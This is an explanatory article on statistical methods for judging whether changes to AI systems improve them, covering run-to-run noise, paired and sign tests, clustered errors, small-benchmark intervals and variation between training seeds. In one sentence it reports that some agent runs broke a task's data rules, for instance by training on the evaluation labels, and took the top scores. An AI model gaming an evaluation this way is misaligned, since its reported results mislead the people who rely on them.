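# Statistical validation and causal ablation methods for evaluating changes to AI systems

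## What a test of a change has to establish

Statistical validation tests whether a change to an AI system made it better, by comparing scores from before and after the change and working out how easily chance alone could have produced the difference. The change might be an altered training recipe, an added line in a prompt, a new tool for an agent (a language model that works through a task in steps and can act on files or programs), or an agent's rewrite of part of its own code. Causal ablation tests which part of the change was responsible for the improvement, by removing or replacing one part of the system, leaving the rest as it was, and measuring how much the score drops.

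Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, pointed out that evaluations of language models are experiments, but that the literature on them had largely ignored what other sciences know about planning and analysing experiments. Researchers printed the best score in bold without necessarily testing it for statistical significance.

### The same system, scored twice

If a developer scores an unchanged AI system twice on the same list of tasks, the two scores will usually differ a little. If the developer edits the prompt between the two runs and the edit has no effect, a higher second score would look like an improvement, and a lower one might lead the developer to discard a harmless edit.

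Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured how much scores vary between repeated runs in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*. They ran six coding agents at two settings each, ten times per configuration, on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues for an agent to fix. One agent, built on the open model Qwen3-32B, solved 21.4% of the issues in its worst run and 26.4% in its best. Across the twelve configurations, the gap between worst and best ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. A developer with only two runs would typically see a smaller gap, roughly two points for the Qwen agent, whose runs had a standard deviation of 1.4 points. That is still enough to matter, because developers announce gains of two or three points in papers and model releases.

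The *baseline* is the system before a change, and the *candidate* is the system with the change applied. The *evaluation set* is the fixed collection of tasks on which the developer scores both. *True performance* is the average score a system would get over the whole population of tasks from which the evaluation set is sampled. Nobody can observe true performance, because nobody can list every task in that population, such as every bug a coding agent might meet. Developers therefore use the score on the evaluation set to estimate it.

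The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) makes the same distinction in *New Report* (2026). It separates "benchmark accuracy", which concerns the questions in the set, from "generalized accuracy", which concerns the wider universe of similar questions, and notes that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Occasionally only the fixed questions matter, as in a driving test whose questions are public, but usually the wider universe matters too. Random sampling is a convenient assumption, since people compile evaluation sets by hand. Formulas for sampling error cannot detect poorly chosen tasks.

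### Where the noise comes from

The choice of tasks introduces noise, which Wang (2025) calls data noise in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*. It is the easiest source of noise to overlook because rerunning the same tasks never exposes it. In Wang's example, model A answers a random 50 of 100 true-or-false questions correctly and model B answers a random 52 correctly. Both models are deterministic, so a rerun would give the same scores, but a different 100 questions from the same source could easily have put A ahead.

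Monday's and Tuesday's results differed because the model's output is random. A language model normally picks each word by a weighted draw, and a setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature zero the model should always pick the likeliest word, but rounding in the arithmetic and the way servers batch requests together still change some choices. Bjarnason and colleagues found that run-to-run variation persisted at that setting. Two runs of an agent often diverge within the first few percent of their text and go on to try different solutions. Wang calls variation in the answers to a fixed question prediction noise. The total variance of a score is exactly the sum of the data variance and the prediction variance.

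The problem persists in newer systems. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) tested six pairings of agent and model on one task, improving a program that predicts late flights, and ran each pairing 52 times. The typical standard deviation between identical runs was 0.0107 on their accuracy scale, larger than the 0.0095 gap between the highest and lowest pairing averages. Comparing two pairings on three runs each would have put the weaker one ahead 28% to 44% of the time.

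The grader is a third source of random variation. Unit tests can grade code, but developers often use another language model to grade essays or customer replies, and its scores for the same answer can vary. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two models graded the same answers to 29 questions over 50 trials, and the judges' own randomness accounted for 44.7% of the variance in scores. Both judges were small, older models, so the share may differ for a current one. Averaging repeated scores reduces this variation but cannot remove a consistent bias. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of essay grading, found that averaging repeated calls made a judge's scores more stable but no more accurate.

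When a change involves training, the seed also matters, because this number fixes the random choices in a run, such as the order in which the model sees its training examples. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, spent weeks trying to raise the score of models they had trained to reason in Greek, and built five further training corpora to do so. They then trained one configuration three times, changing only the seed. The scores were 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4, a range of 7.7 points, wider than every difference between recipes they had been interpreting. They had assumed, without checking, that running a recipe twice would give the same score. Three runs are too few to measure the seed noise precisely, but enough to refute that assumption.

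### Three questions about a higher score

When a candidate outscores its baseline, three questions remain: whether its true performance is higher, whether the named change caused the difference, and whether somebody chose the comparison because it came out well. A headline figure alone isn't enough to answer any of them. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (Krishnamachari, 2026) uses the example of a claim that one scheduling method "improves mean latency by 60%" over another, and shows that the claim is equally consistent with a real improvement, one lucky seed, or an unrealistic test workload.

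The answers can differ, as an invented example shows. A shop uses an agent to answer customers' emails. Someone adds an instruction to the prompt to look up the order before replying, and the score on a set of test emails rises by four points.

Perhaps the shop used ten thousand test e-mails, which all but rules out luck, but the company hosting the model switched to a better one between the two runs, and the staff chose the instruction because it scored highest of the twenty they tried. The gain is then real, but the instruction did not cause it. Or perhaps the staff ran both versions side by side on the same model, changing only the instruction. But they used just fifty e-mails, so four points means two e-mails, and they again reported only the best of twenty attempts. Any true effect would come from the instruction, but there may be no effect. Or perhaps they chose one instruction beforehand,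 tried no others and reported the result, but they used fifty e-mails and the model changed between runs. Although they did not select that result for its score, it is still no evidence that the instruction helps.

### Null hypotheses, p-values and intervals

To judge whether a difference is real, a statistician tries to reject a claim called the *null hypothesis*. When a change is meant to improve performance, the null hypothesis is usually that the candidate and the baseline have the same true performance. The *p-value* is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the null hypothesis and every other assumption behind the calculation were true. Many researchers call a result "statistically significant" when its p-value is at or below 0.05.

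Wang's two models will do for a worked case. The *standard error* is the typical distance between an estimate and the true value caused by sampling alone. For a model that gets half of 100 questions right it is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100), or 5 percentage points, and for the difference between two such models it is √(5² + 5²), about 7 points. Next to that, B's lead of 2 points is tiny. If the models were equally good, a gap of 2 or more in either direction would turn up about four times in five, so the p-value is roughly 0.8. A 95% *confidence interval* extends 1.96 standard errors to each side of the estimate, here from about −12 to +16 points, so the data are compatible with a B much worse than A and with a B much better. (The sum treats the two models' successes as unrelated. Real models tend to find the same questions hard, and a paired test, which compares them question by question, makes use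 of that.)

The "95%" in a 95% confidence interval describes the method, since any single interval either contains the true value or does not. If researchers computed such intervals over many valid studies, about 95% of them would contain the true value.

People often misread these quantities. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) lists 25 misreadings. The first is that a p-value of 0.01 means the null hypothesis has a 1% chance of being true. This is wrong because the calculation assumes the null hypothesis is true. A p-value also doesn't measure the size of an effect. With enough questions, a trivial gain produces a tiny p-value, and with too few, a large gain produces a high one. A high p-value therefore doesn't show that a change did nothing. The American Statistical Association also advises against basing business decisions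 only on whether a p-value passes a threshold, in principles that appear in Retraction Watch's *We're using a common statistical test all wrong* (2016).

Training in statistics does not reliably prevent people from misreading significance tests and confidence intervals. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants. In one study, 80% of the people who taught research methods made at least one mistake about the meaning of a significant result. In another, only about 2% of 562 Dutch students and researchers rejected all six false readings of a confidence interval, although critics have faulted that questionnaire.

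### What it means for a change to cause a gain

At best, a small p-value establishes that the two systems differ as the developer ran them. It doesn't establish which of the differences between them caused the result. Answering that question requires a definition of cause, and the usual one comes from *Statistics and Causal Inference* (Holland, 1986), which built on the work of the statistician Donald Rubin. Let Y(u, t) be the response that a unit u would give under a treatment t, and Y(u, c) its response under an alternative c. The causal effect of t on u, relative to c, is the difference Y(u, t) − Y(u, c).

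For an AI system, the unit is a task, t is the candidate, c is the baseline and Y is the score. The causal effect of a change is the difference in performance between two versions of the system that are alike except for the change. Averaged over the population of tasks, it is the candidate's true performance minus the baseline's. Because the effect is relative to c, "the new tool adds four points" is an incomplete claim until someone specifies what the agent had instead, whether that was no tool, the old tool, or the same budget for more thinking. Ablation designs differ largely in their choice of baseline.

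Holland's difficulty was that nobody can observe how the same subject responds to both treatments. A schoolchild who spends the year in a new arithmetic programme cannot also spend that year in the old one. Software is closer to his example of a light switch, which a person can flick and feel sure of knowing what the light does in each position. A developer can restore the files and give the same task to both versions. Holland names two assumptions behind this confidence. The response under the alternative must not depend on when it is measured, which would fail if the light flickered by itself, and the earlier trial must not affect the later one.

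AI systems can break both assumptions. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka fixed the agent versions and model names, but they could not control the company serving the model, which may install a different build or send requests to other machines between runs. The grader can change as well. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, an upgrade within one family of judge models shifted scores by up to 13% of the scale, more than enough to hide the effect of a prompt edit. A baseline run that leaves notes or half-finished files in a shared folder may also help the candidate that runs after it. Each of these is a *confound*, something besides the change under test that differs between the compared systems and could explain the result. Krishnamachari recommends running both versions under the same conditions, on the same machine and the same day, and shuffling the order so that slow drift affects both similarly. Outputs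 still vary randomly under these conditions, which makes a single pair of runs on one task nearly worthless and is the reason to estimate an average over many tasks instead.

### Results that someone picked

One assumption behind a p-value, which appears in no formula, is that nobody chose to present the result because its p-value was small. Greenland and colleagues stress that a p-value may be tiny because the null hypothesis is false, because the researchers departed from their protocol, or because they ran many analyses and showed the best. A reader can't tell these cases apart from the p-value alone, and so can't interpret a single reported comparison without knowing how many others were run.

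Developers can select favourable results without being dishonest. They may try several prompts and keep the best, or measure speed, cost and accuracy and lead with whichever improved. Selecting runs by score can also favour flawed ones. In Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka's main experiment, 10 of 312 runs broke the task's rules on data, for instance by training on the labelled file meant for evaluation, and those ten included the seven highest scores. Krishnamachari advises fixing one primary metric before the experiment and keeping to it. Pre-registration goes further by making a dated record of the hypothesis, the test and the decision rule before anyone has seen results.

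### A three-point gain

Suppose a developer has an evaluation set of 500 questions, with each answer scored right or wrong. The baseline answers 300 correctly (60%) and the candidate answers 315 (63%). The developer has to decide whether the candidate should replace the baseline. The candidate's net gain of 15 may come from answering 15 more questions correctly and losing none, or from gaining many more while getting others wrong that the baseline had answered correctly.

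## Statistical significance: separating a difference from question noise

Luck would be a poor explanation for the three-point lead if the candidate gained 15 questions and lost none, but a good one if it gained 126 and lost 111. The totals are the same in both cases, so the developer has to compare the two systems question by question to tell which occurred.

### The standard error of a score and of a difference

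Let n be the number of questions, sᵢ the score on question i (1 for right, 0 for wrong, or a fraction for partial credit) and s̄ the average score. Miller estimates the standard error of s̄ as

SE = √(Var(s) / n), with Var(s) = Σ(sᵢ − s̄)² / (n − 1).

Σ means a sum over the questions, and Var(s), the variance, is roughly the average squared distance of a question's score from the mean. Because n is under a square root, halving the standard error takes four times as many questions. When every answer is either right or wrong, the formula reduces to √(s̄(1 − s̄) / n). The baseline's standard error is then √(0.60 × 0.40 / 500), or 2.19 percentage points, and the candidate's is 2.16. This simpler formula does not work for partial credit. Miller notes that the report on Meta's Llama 3 models used it there, which tends to make the error bars too wide.

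For two systems A and B whose scores are unrelated, the standard error of the difference is

SE(unpaired) = √(SE_A² + SE_B²).

In the example, the standard error is about 3.1 points. The candidate's lead of 3.0 points is slightly less than one standard error, the 95% interval runs from −3 to +9 points, and the two-sided p-value is about 0.33, so the lead is not statistically significant by this calculation. The calculation is appropriate if the two systems answered different questions, and it is often the only one an outsider can do with just the published totals.

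### Why pairing helps

The developer has more than the totals. On each question i there is a paired difference dᵢ, the candidate's score minus the baseline's. It is +1 where only the candidate succeeded, −1 where only the baseline did, and 0 where both succeeded or both failed. The standard error of the average difference comes from the same formula as before, with d in place of s:

SE(paired) = √(Var(d) / n).

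Suppose the candidate alone solves 30 questions and the baseline alone solves 15. The other 455 differences are zero, so Var(d) is about 0.089 and the standard error falls to 1.3 points. The 95% interval now runs from +0.4 to +5.6 points.

The reduction comes from the last term in

Var(d) = Var(s_A) + Var(s_B) − 2 Cov(s_A, s_B).

The covariance, Cov, is large when the two systems succeed on mostly the same questions. If another draw of 500 questions happened to contain more hard ones, both systems would score lower and the difference between them would barely move. The unpaired formula counts that shared rise and fall as noise, and the paired formula cancels it. When the two variances are equal, pairing multiplies the variance of the difference by 1 − r, where r is the correlation between the systems' scores. In the example r is about 0.81, so pairing does the work of a fivefold increase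 in questions. (Miller's own illustration, with r = 0.5, puts the saving at a third. His formula gives a half.)

Four ways of reaching the same totals show how much depends on the overlap:

| Only the candidate correct | Only the baseline correct | Paired standard error (points) | 95% interval (points) | One-sided p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0 | 0.8 | +1.5 to +4.5 | 0.00003 |
| 30 | 15 | 1.3 | +0.4 to +5.6 | 0.02 |
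| 60 | 45 | 2.0 | −1.0 to +7.0 | 0.09 |
| 126 | 111 | 3.1 | −3.0 to +9.0 | 0.18 |

The bottom row shows the counts expected if the two systems' successes were unrelated (0.63 × 0.40 × 500 = 126), and its standard error matches the unpaired one.

Real systems' results overlap a good deal. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) made 40 comparisons among five open models on four public benchmarks. To detect the same gap equally reliably, the unpaired calculation needed a median of 2.15 times as many questions as the paired one, and more than five times as many in the comparison most favourable to pairing. Wang's rule of thumb, drawn from a much larger collection of model pairs, is that the paired standard error of a difference is about the same as the standard error of one model's score. That would be 2.2 points here, close to the row with 60 and 45. Wang expects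 pairing to help more when the two systems are closely related, such as a baseline and its edited copy.

A chart with a separate error bar for each system cannot show any of this. The 95% intervals for the two scores, roughly 56–64% and 59–67%, overlap heavily whether the candidate gained 15 questions and lost none or gained 126 and lost 111. Arawjo (2026), in *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, also points out that AI companies usually draw bars one standard error to each side, often without a label. Such a bar has only about a 68% chance of capturing the true value, but readers tend to assume that it almost certainly does.

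### The sign test

For right-or-wrong scores, the developer can get a p-value by counting. Set aside the questions on which the systems agree. The null hypothesis is that, where exactly one system succeeds, it is equally likely to be either of them. The number of wins for the candidate then behaves like the number of heads in a series of fair coin tosses. With f wins for the candidate and b for the baseline, the one-sided p-value is the probability of at least f heads in f + b tosses:

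p = Σ C(f + b, k) / 2^(f + b), summed over k from f to f + b,

where C(f + b, k) is the number of ways to choose k tosses out of f + b. At least 30 heads in 45 tosses has a probability of 0.018. At least 60 in 105 has a probability of about 0.09, although the lead is 15 in both cases. The extra 60 disagreements cancel out in the totals and add only noise.

The two-sided version, called the exact McNemar test, doubles these figures to 0.036 and 0.17. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) explains the test in terms of "fixes" and "breaks". In its example, a repair method fixes eight of 20 problems and breaks one. The two-sided p-value is 0.04, so even 20 problems can be enough when the effect is large and lopsided. A one-sided test suits a developer who will adopt the candidate only if it is better, provided the developer chose that direction before seeing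 the scores, since choosing it afterwards just halves the p-value.

The sign test does not assume a bell curve, but it is slightly conservative. In Kotawala's simulations with 500 questions, it detected a real difference in a median of 76% of trials, against 79% for the usual approximation.

### Questions that come in groups

All these formulas treat the questions as independent draws. Many evaluation sets are not built that way. A reading test may attach a dozen questions to one passage, and a model that misunderstands the passage will probably miss several of them, so the twelve results carry less information than twelve results from separate passages. Miller corrects for this with a clustered standard error:

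SE(clustered) = √(SE² + (1/n²) Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)),

where the sum runs over every ordered pair of different questions i and j that belong to the same group. If two questions about a passage both score above the mean, or both below it, their product is positive and the standard error grows. If scores within groups are unrelated, the products roughly cancel. If every question in a group always gets the same score, the group counts as a single observation.

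The correction can be large. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller measured a clustered standard error of 1.34 points for an Anthropic model, three times the ordinary 0.44. On MGSM, which poses each of 250 mathematics problems in ten languages, the clustered error was nearly twice the ordinary one. On RACE-H, another reading test, it was only a tenth larger.

To compare two systems, the developer applies the same formula to the paired differences. When groups are equal in size, a shorter approximation is to multiply the variance by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of questions per group and ρ is the correlation between results within a group. Suppose the example's 500 questions were five each about 100 passages, and the paired differences within a passage had a correlation of 0.25. The variance would double. With 30 wins against 15, the standard error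 would rise from 1.3 to 1.9 points, and the interval would widen to between −0.7 and +6.7 points. The sign test's p-value of 0.018 would also be too small, because the test treats the 45 disagreements as independent even though they are concentrated in a few passages.

In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) measured how misleading an evaluation can be when its problems come from few sources. The test used GSM-Symbolic, which generates many variants of each school arithmetic problem from a template. When a small mathematics model answered 100 problems from 100 different templates, the standard deviation of its score across draws of problems was 2.7 points. With ten variants from each of ten templates, it was 9.2 points. The ordinary 95% intervals stayed about as narrow as before, and only 51% of them contained the right value.

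A common fix is the cluster bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples whole groups from the data and measures how much the average varies. It raised coverage from 51% to 85%, which is still too low. Coverage was 53% for 40 SWE-bench tasks from two code repositories, and zero for 40 tasks from a single repository, because there was no second repository to resample. Qiu instead estimates ρ from other data, such as earlier systems' results on the same benchmark, and widens the ordinary interval by a factor of √(1 + (m − 1)ρ). This restored coverage to between 93% and 98%. A developer who tests many versions of a system on one benchmark already has the data needed to estimate ρ.

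Choosing the groups takes some judgement. Kotawala grouped the 12,032 questions of MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge, by its 14 subjects. The models ranked fourth and fifth were 6.6 points apart, a gap that 432 independent questions would have been enough to detect reliably. With the subjects as groups, the requirement rose to 13,621 questions, more than the test contains, because the gap came mostly from particular subjects. But a new edition of the test would presumably cover the same 14 subjects, and Qiu found that when the mix of subjects and difficulty levels stays fixed from one draw to the next, the extra variance from those groupings disappears. Kotawala's larger figure is therefore relevant to whether the ranking would hold in new subjects, but too pessimistic if only the existing 14 matter. Passages, templates and repositories are clearer cases for grouping, since a new edition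 would use different ones.

### Several answers to each question

Because a model's output is random, a developer can also reduce noise by asking each question several times and averaging. Let xᵢ be the average score the system would get on question i over endless attempts, σᵢ² the variance of single attempts around that average, and K the number of attempts. The variance of the overall score is then

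(Var(x) + E[σ²] / K) / n,

where E[σ²] is the average of σᵢ² over the questions. Repetition shrinks only the second term, the prediction noise.

In Miller's example, the probability of answering a question correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, so Var(x) is 1/12 and E[σ²] is 1/6. Compared with one attempt per question, two attempts cut the variance by a third, four by half and six by five ninths. The reduction can never exceed two thirds. More attempts stop being worthwhile once E[σ²]/K is small compared with Var(x). If adding a new question takes no more effort than collecting another answer, adding questions is better, because n divides both terms.

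In a paired comparison, extra attempts per question keep reducing the noise for longer, because the first term becomes the variance, across questions, of the true difference between the systems. For a small edit that variance may be close to zero, leaving random answers as the source of nearly all the noise. When Wang compared two training runs from the same checkpoint (a saved copy of a model) on SWE-bench Verified, the standard error from the choice of questions was about a sixth of the standard error from random answers, so the two would be equal only after 36 attempts per question. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang puts the typical standard error of a difference at 6 points unpaired, 4 points paired, and 1 to 2 points with both pairing and averaging. Together, pairing and averaging lower the smallest gap that reaches p < 0.05 from 11 points to between 2 and 4.

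When a model answers each of 500 questions five times, the five answers to a question are correlated, as are answers to questions about a shared passage. Treating all 2,500 answers as independent therefore makes the standard error too small. The safe procedure is to average the five answers to each question and then calculate the standard error with n = 500. Averaging does not account for variation between training seeds, since every answer comes from the same trained model.

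Miller advises against lowering the temperature to remove randomness, although it may take less compute than averaging repeated attempts at each question. Suppose a model's chances of success on a set of true-or-false questions are spread evenly between 0 and 1. At temperature zero, each chance above one half becomes a certain success and each chance below it a certain failure, so the variance of these chances across questions, Var(x), triples from 1/12 to 1/4. The total variance for a single attempt stays the same, but the developer can no longer reduce it by averaging repeated attempts. The average score may also shift, in which case the developer is measuring a different system from the one people will use.

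### Small benchmarks

The use of 1.96 standard errors in a 95% interval relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), under which the average of many independent scores follows a normal distribution, or bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that many important evaluation sets are too small for the theorem to apply. Specialist tasks with expert-checked answers are expensive to write, and a contest such as the AIME mathematics exam has only 15 problems.

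They tested the methods on simulated data, where the true accuracy is known. They drew 100 true accuracies at random between 0 and 1, generated 200 sets of results for each at sizes of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions, and counted how often each kind of interval contained the true accuracy. The normal 95% interval contained it 92.5% of the time at 100 questions, and less often at smaller sizes. Intervals from the ordinary bootstrap, which redraws individual questions, also contained it less than 95% of the time, as did intervals from Miller's clustered standard errors on small sets of grouped questions.

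Some failures of the normal interval are obvious without a simulation. If a model solves all 15 problems, s̄(1 − s̄) is zero and the interval runs from 100% to 100%, which would mean the model is certain to solve every such problem. For a single score, Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval, which contains every possible true accuracy θ within 1.96 × √(θ(1 − θ)/n) of the observed score. Because the standard error is calculated from θ instead of the observed score, the interval does not shrink to a single point when the observed score is perfect. For 15 out of 15, it runs from 80% to 100%. The exact Clopper–Pearson interval guarantees at least 95% coverage but is usually wider than necessary.

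They also recommend Bayesian intervals, which start from a prior (how plausible each possible accuracy was before the test) and update it with the results. If all accuracies start out equally plausible, 15 correct answers out of 15 give an interval from 79% to 99.8%. For paired comparisons, the method draws thousands of random combinations of two accuracies and a correlation, and weights each by how well it accounts for the four observed counts (both right, only A right, only B right, neither right). The weighted draws then give the interval for the difference. In the small paired simulations, only Bayesian methods came close to their stated coverage. The choice of prior is disputable, but Bayesian coverage generally did not fall below that of the normal intervals even when the simulated accuracies came from a distribution that did not match the prior.

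Defenders of the normal approximation reply that it usually suffices when its assumptions hold. Bowyer and colleagues agree, but argue that the alternatives are about as easy to use and no worse on large question sets. In their appendix, paired normal intervals and Bayesian intervals had very similar coverage when the two systems were equally good. Kotawala's simulations with 500 questions also support the approximation, since every paired test tried had a false-alarm rate within about one percentage point of the intended 5%. Either method will do for the 500-question example.

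In a paired comparison, the number of disagreements matters more than the number of questions. Suppose two systems differ on only four of 500 questions and the candidate wins all four. The normal interval for the gain excludes zero, running from just above it to 1.6 points, but the sign test is not significant. Its p-value is the probability of four heads in four coin tosses, which is 1/16 or about 0.06, and 0.125 if two-sided. The sign test can't reach 0.05 with fewer than five disagreements, so a developer in that position needs more data.

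### evalci

These methods are decades old, but few developers want to program them by hand. Arawjo cites a finding that only 16% of 445 benchmark papers ran any statistical test. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) presents a free Python library that packages the standard methods. The library takes a table with one row per answer, listing the question, model and score. It can also read the output of two widely used evaluation programs, lm-evaluation-harness and HELM.

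For a single score, evalci computes Wilson, Clopper–Pearson and bootstrap intervals. For comparing two systems, it offers the McNemar test, a bootstrap test and a permutation test. The permutation test randomly flips the signs of the paired differences and counts how often this produces a gap as large as the real one. It is useful for partial credit and averaged answers, where counting wins discards information. evalci also includes the cluster bootstrap, sample-size calculations and corrections for testing many pairs at once. Chandrahas checked the routines against an established statistics package or complete enumeration of small cases. With 25 or more disagreements, evalci replaces the exact McNemar calculation with an approximation, but this makes little difference. For 30 wins against 15, the approximate p-value is 0.037 and the exact one is 0.036.

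As a demonstration, Chandrahas used the Llama 3 report's accuracies for nine models on MMLU, a test of 14,042 questions. After correction for all 36 possible comparisons, three of the eight gaps between adjacent models in the ranking were not significant. The test had to be unpaired because the report gave only totals. With the individual answers, some of those three gaps might have been significant. The software also has the weaknesses of the methods it uses. For example, the cluster bootstrap fails when there are only a few groups.

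### Whether a significant gain matters

The sign test gives the same p-value of 0.018 for 30 wins against 15 whether the evaluation set has 500 questions or 5,000. In the larger set the gain would be 0.3 points instead of 3, which may be too little to justify adopting the change.

Kotawala compared two models on 10,042 questions from HellaSwag, a test of common-sense sentence completion, and found a gap of 0.46 points. The usual approximation gave a p-value of 0.049 and the exact test gave 0.054, so whether the gap was significant at the 0.05 level depended on the method. For most purposes the choice hardly matters, because the interval for the gap runs from about zero to 0.9 points. A buyer who would pay extra only for a two-point advantage can already decide not to.

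In the 500-question example, the gain with 30 wins against 15 is significant, but the lower end of the interval is only 0.4 points. If the candidate costs twice as much to run and the developer wants at least two points in return, the test has not shown that the change is worthwhile. With 60 wins against 45, the gain is not significant, but the data are compatible with both a true gain of six points and a small loss. It would be a mistake to discard the candidate as useless, or to declare it harmless without a different test.

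An average also gives every question the same weight. The 15 questions that only the baseline solved might be obscure puzzles, or they might all be refund requests. The developer can find out by reading them.

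## Variation between training runs

The interval of +0.4 to +5.6 points for 30 wins against 15 applies only to the two systems compared. It is the right interval if the candidate is a newly trained model and the developer only wants to know whether to deploy it. But if the developer wants to know whether the new training recipe is better, and plans to reuse it, the interval is too narrow, because running the recipe again with another seed would have produced a different model with a different score.

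### One trained model, one observation

The *unit of replication* is whatever a researcher has to repeat independently to support a claim. For a claim about a training method, that unit is the training run, so each trained model is one observation, however many questions it answers. Similarly, a researcher who takes a thousand blood-pressure readings from one patient in a drug trial learns a lot about that patient but little about the drug.

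Suppose a developer trains R models with the same method and scores each on n questions. The variance of the method's average score is

Var(ȳ) = σ_B² / R + σ_W² / (R n).

The between-run variance, σ_B², measures how far the models' true performances differ from one another. The within-run variance, σ_W², measures how much one model's results vary from question to question and answer to answer. Only the second term contains n, so more questions can't make up for too few runs. Say that σ_B is 4 points and that the questions add a standard error of 2 points for a single model. One run then has a total standard error of 4.5 points. Ten times as many questions bring it down to 4.0, while ten runs on the original number of questions, which take just as many answers, bring it down to 1.4. (The formula treats the within-run errors as independent. If all the models answer the same questions, extra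 runs do not average away the luck of that draw, but pairing removes most of it from a comparison of two methods.)

Choosing the wrong unit of analysis can greatly change a p-value. *Perturb the Thought, Not the Pixels* (2026) describes a new way of training models that read images, which beat the standard method by 1.0 point with one training seed and by 0.7 with another. Pooling 21,342 question records from both seeds gives a p-value of 0.00027. Treating each pair of runs as one observation leaves only two observations, and their average divided by its standard error (the t statistic) is 5.7. With so few observations, that gives a p-value of about 0.1. The paper includes the caution that its single-run tests "compare specific checkpoints, not seed distributions".

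Three runs per method can be enough to detect a large effect. *Visual Evidence Prototype-Guided Policy Optimization for Visual Reasoning* (2026) compares its method with an established one by training Qwen3.5-9B three times with each. The new method led by 3.24, 3.70 and 2.50 points on the average of 14 benchmarks. The mean lead is 3.15 points (t = 9.0, p = 0.012), with a 95% interval from 1.64 to 4.65 points. The interval extends 4.30 standard errors to each side of the mean, compared with 1.96 for a large sample, because three values give a poor estimate of the standard deviation.

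Comparing methods on a single run each can also make the worse one look better. *When Correct Solutions Repeat* (2026) compares a new training method with a standard one on AIME problems. The new method's first-attempt solve rate was 1.0 points higher with the seed used for the main experiment, but 0.1 and 0.5 points lower with two other seeds. The share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts was higher for the new method with all three seeds, by 3.4, 4.4 and 2.3 points. The same run-level test gives a p-value of about 0.03 for the gain on this second measure.

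### How far apart identical runs land

When Kirouane and Petrocheilos retrained their Greek model, the run that scored 68.7 was much worse in particular areas rather than slightly worse at everything. It scored 36 on logic problems, against 54 and 56 in the other two runs, and left out the requested final answer line 41% of the time, against 3% and 10%. All three models still reasoned in Greek. Two or three runs could therefore support a claim about the language of the reasoning, but were far too few to support one about accuracy.

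They worked out how many runs they would have needed. To detect a true difference Δ with 90% power (a 90% chance of a significant result if the difference is real) at the 5% level, each method needs about

R = 2 × ((1.96 + 1.28) × σ_B / Δ)²

runs. With σ_B at 4.4 points, that is 11 runs per method for the largest effect they had seen, 6.3 points, and 40 for an effect of 3.2 points. They could afford neither. The formula also assumes a bell curve, which is doubtful if roughly one run in three collapses.

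Other training set-ups vary much less between runs. In *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026), three runs of a common reinforcement-learning method (training that rewards good answers) averaged 49.5, 50.2 and 50.2 over six mathematics benchmarks. Scores on AIME 2024, the smallest of the six, varied more, from 24.2 to 26.5. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports large variation in benchmark accuracy across eight seeds for models with 1.3 billion parameters, though HellaSwag scores were fairly stable. Because variation depends on the set-up and the benchmark, a developer can't safely reuse a noise estimate from a different one of either.

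Fixing only one source of randomness does little to reduce the variation between training runs, because a small disturbance early in training is enough to make two runs diverge. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) trained three sets of five small models. The standard deviation of the final loss was 0.0082 when both the starting weights and the data order varied, 0.0076 when only the weights varied, and 0.0072 when only the order varied.

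Three runs also give only a rough estimate of the noise. In *QGate*, a public archive of experiments on small language models, the independent researcher briantkolb reports that one method had an average loss of 4.3897 over three seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.0051. Over three other seeds, the same method averaged 4.4139, almost five of those standard deviations higher.

Few people repeat a full pretraining run because it is so expensive. *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* (2026), which used three seeds for most of its models of up to 3.1 billion parameters, describes such replication as uncommon at that scale. *Signal and Noise* (2025) proposes a cheaper substitute, which is to measure how much the score varies between the last few checkpoints of a single run. This variation correlated closely with the noise from starting weights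 (R² of 0.82, where 1 would be a perfect fit) and from data order (0.86). Measuring it is a good way to identify noisy benchmarks before paying for repeated runs. I don't expect it to reveal an occasional collapse like the Greek one, since the checkpoints all come from one run.

### The NanoGPT speedrun

Keller Jordan's NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible on eight Nvidia H100 chips. The model must reach a loss of 3.28 on a fixed portion of FineWeb, a collection of web text. The loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to each word fragment that actually came next. Its unit is the nat, and lower is better.

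Because identical code gives a slightly different loss on each run, a contestant could slip under 3.28 by luck. The contest's rules, which Ecosyste.ms' *Modded-NanoGPT* reproduces as they stood in February 2025, therefore require enough run logs to show at p < 0.01 that the *mean* loss is at most 3.28. The natural test is

t = (3.28 − ȳ) / (s / √R),

where ȳ is the mean loss over R runs and s is the standard deviation between them. All the models face the same 10.5 million fragments, so nearly all the noise is between runs. For a record of January 2025, briantkolb quotes a mean of 3.2791 and a standard deviation of 0.0019 over 80 runs. That makes t about 4.2, which passes easily. Ten runs with the same mean and deviation would give 1.5, which fails.

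Between May 2024 and March 2026, a series of small improvements under this rule cut the contest's training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup. METR, an organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, counted 77 records by 36 contributors in that period. Four of the records credit an AI agent alongside a human. The number of failed attempts behind the records is unknown.

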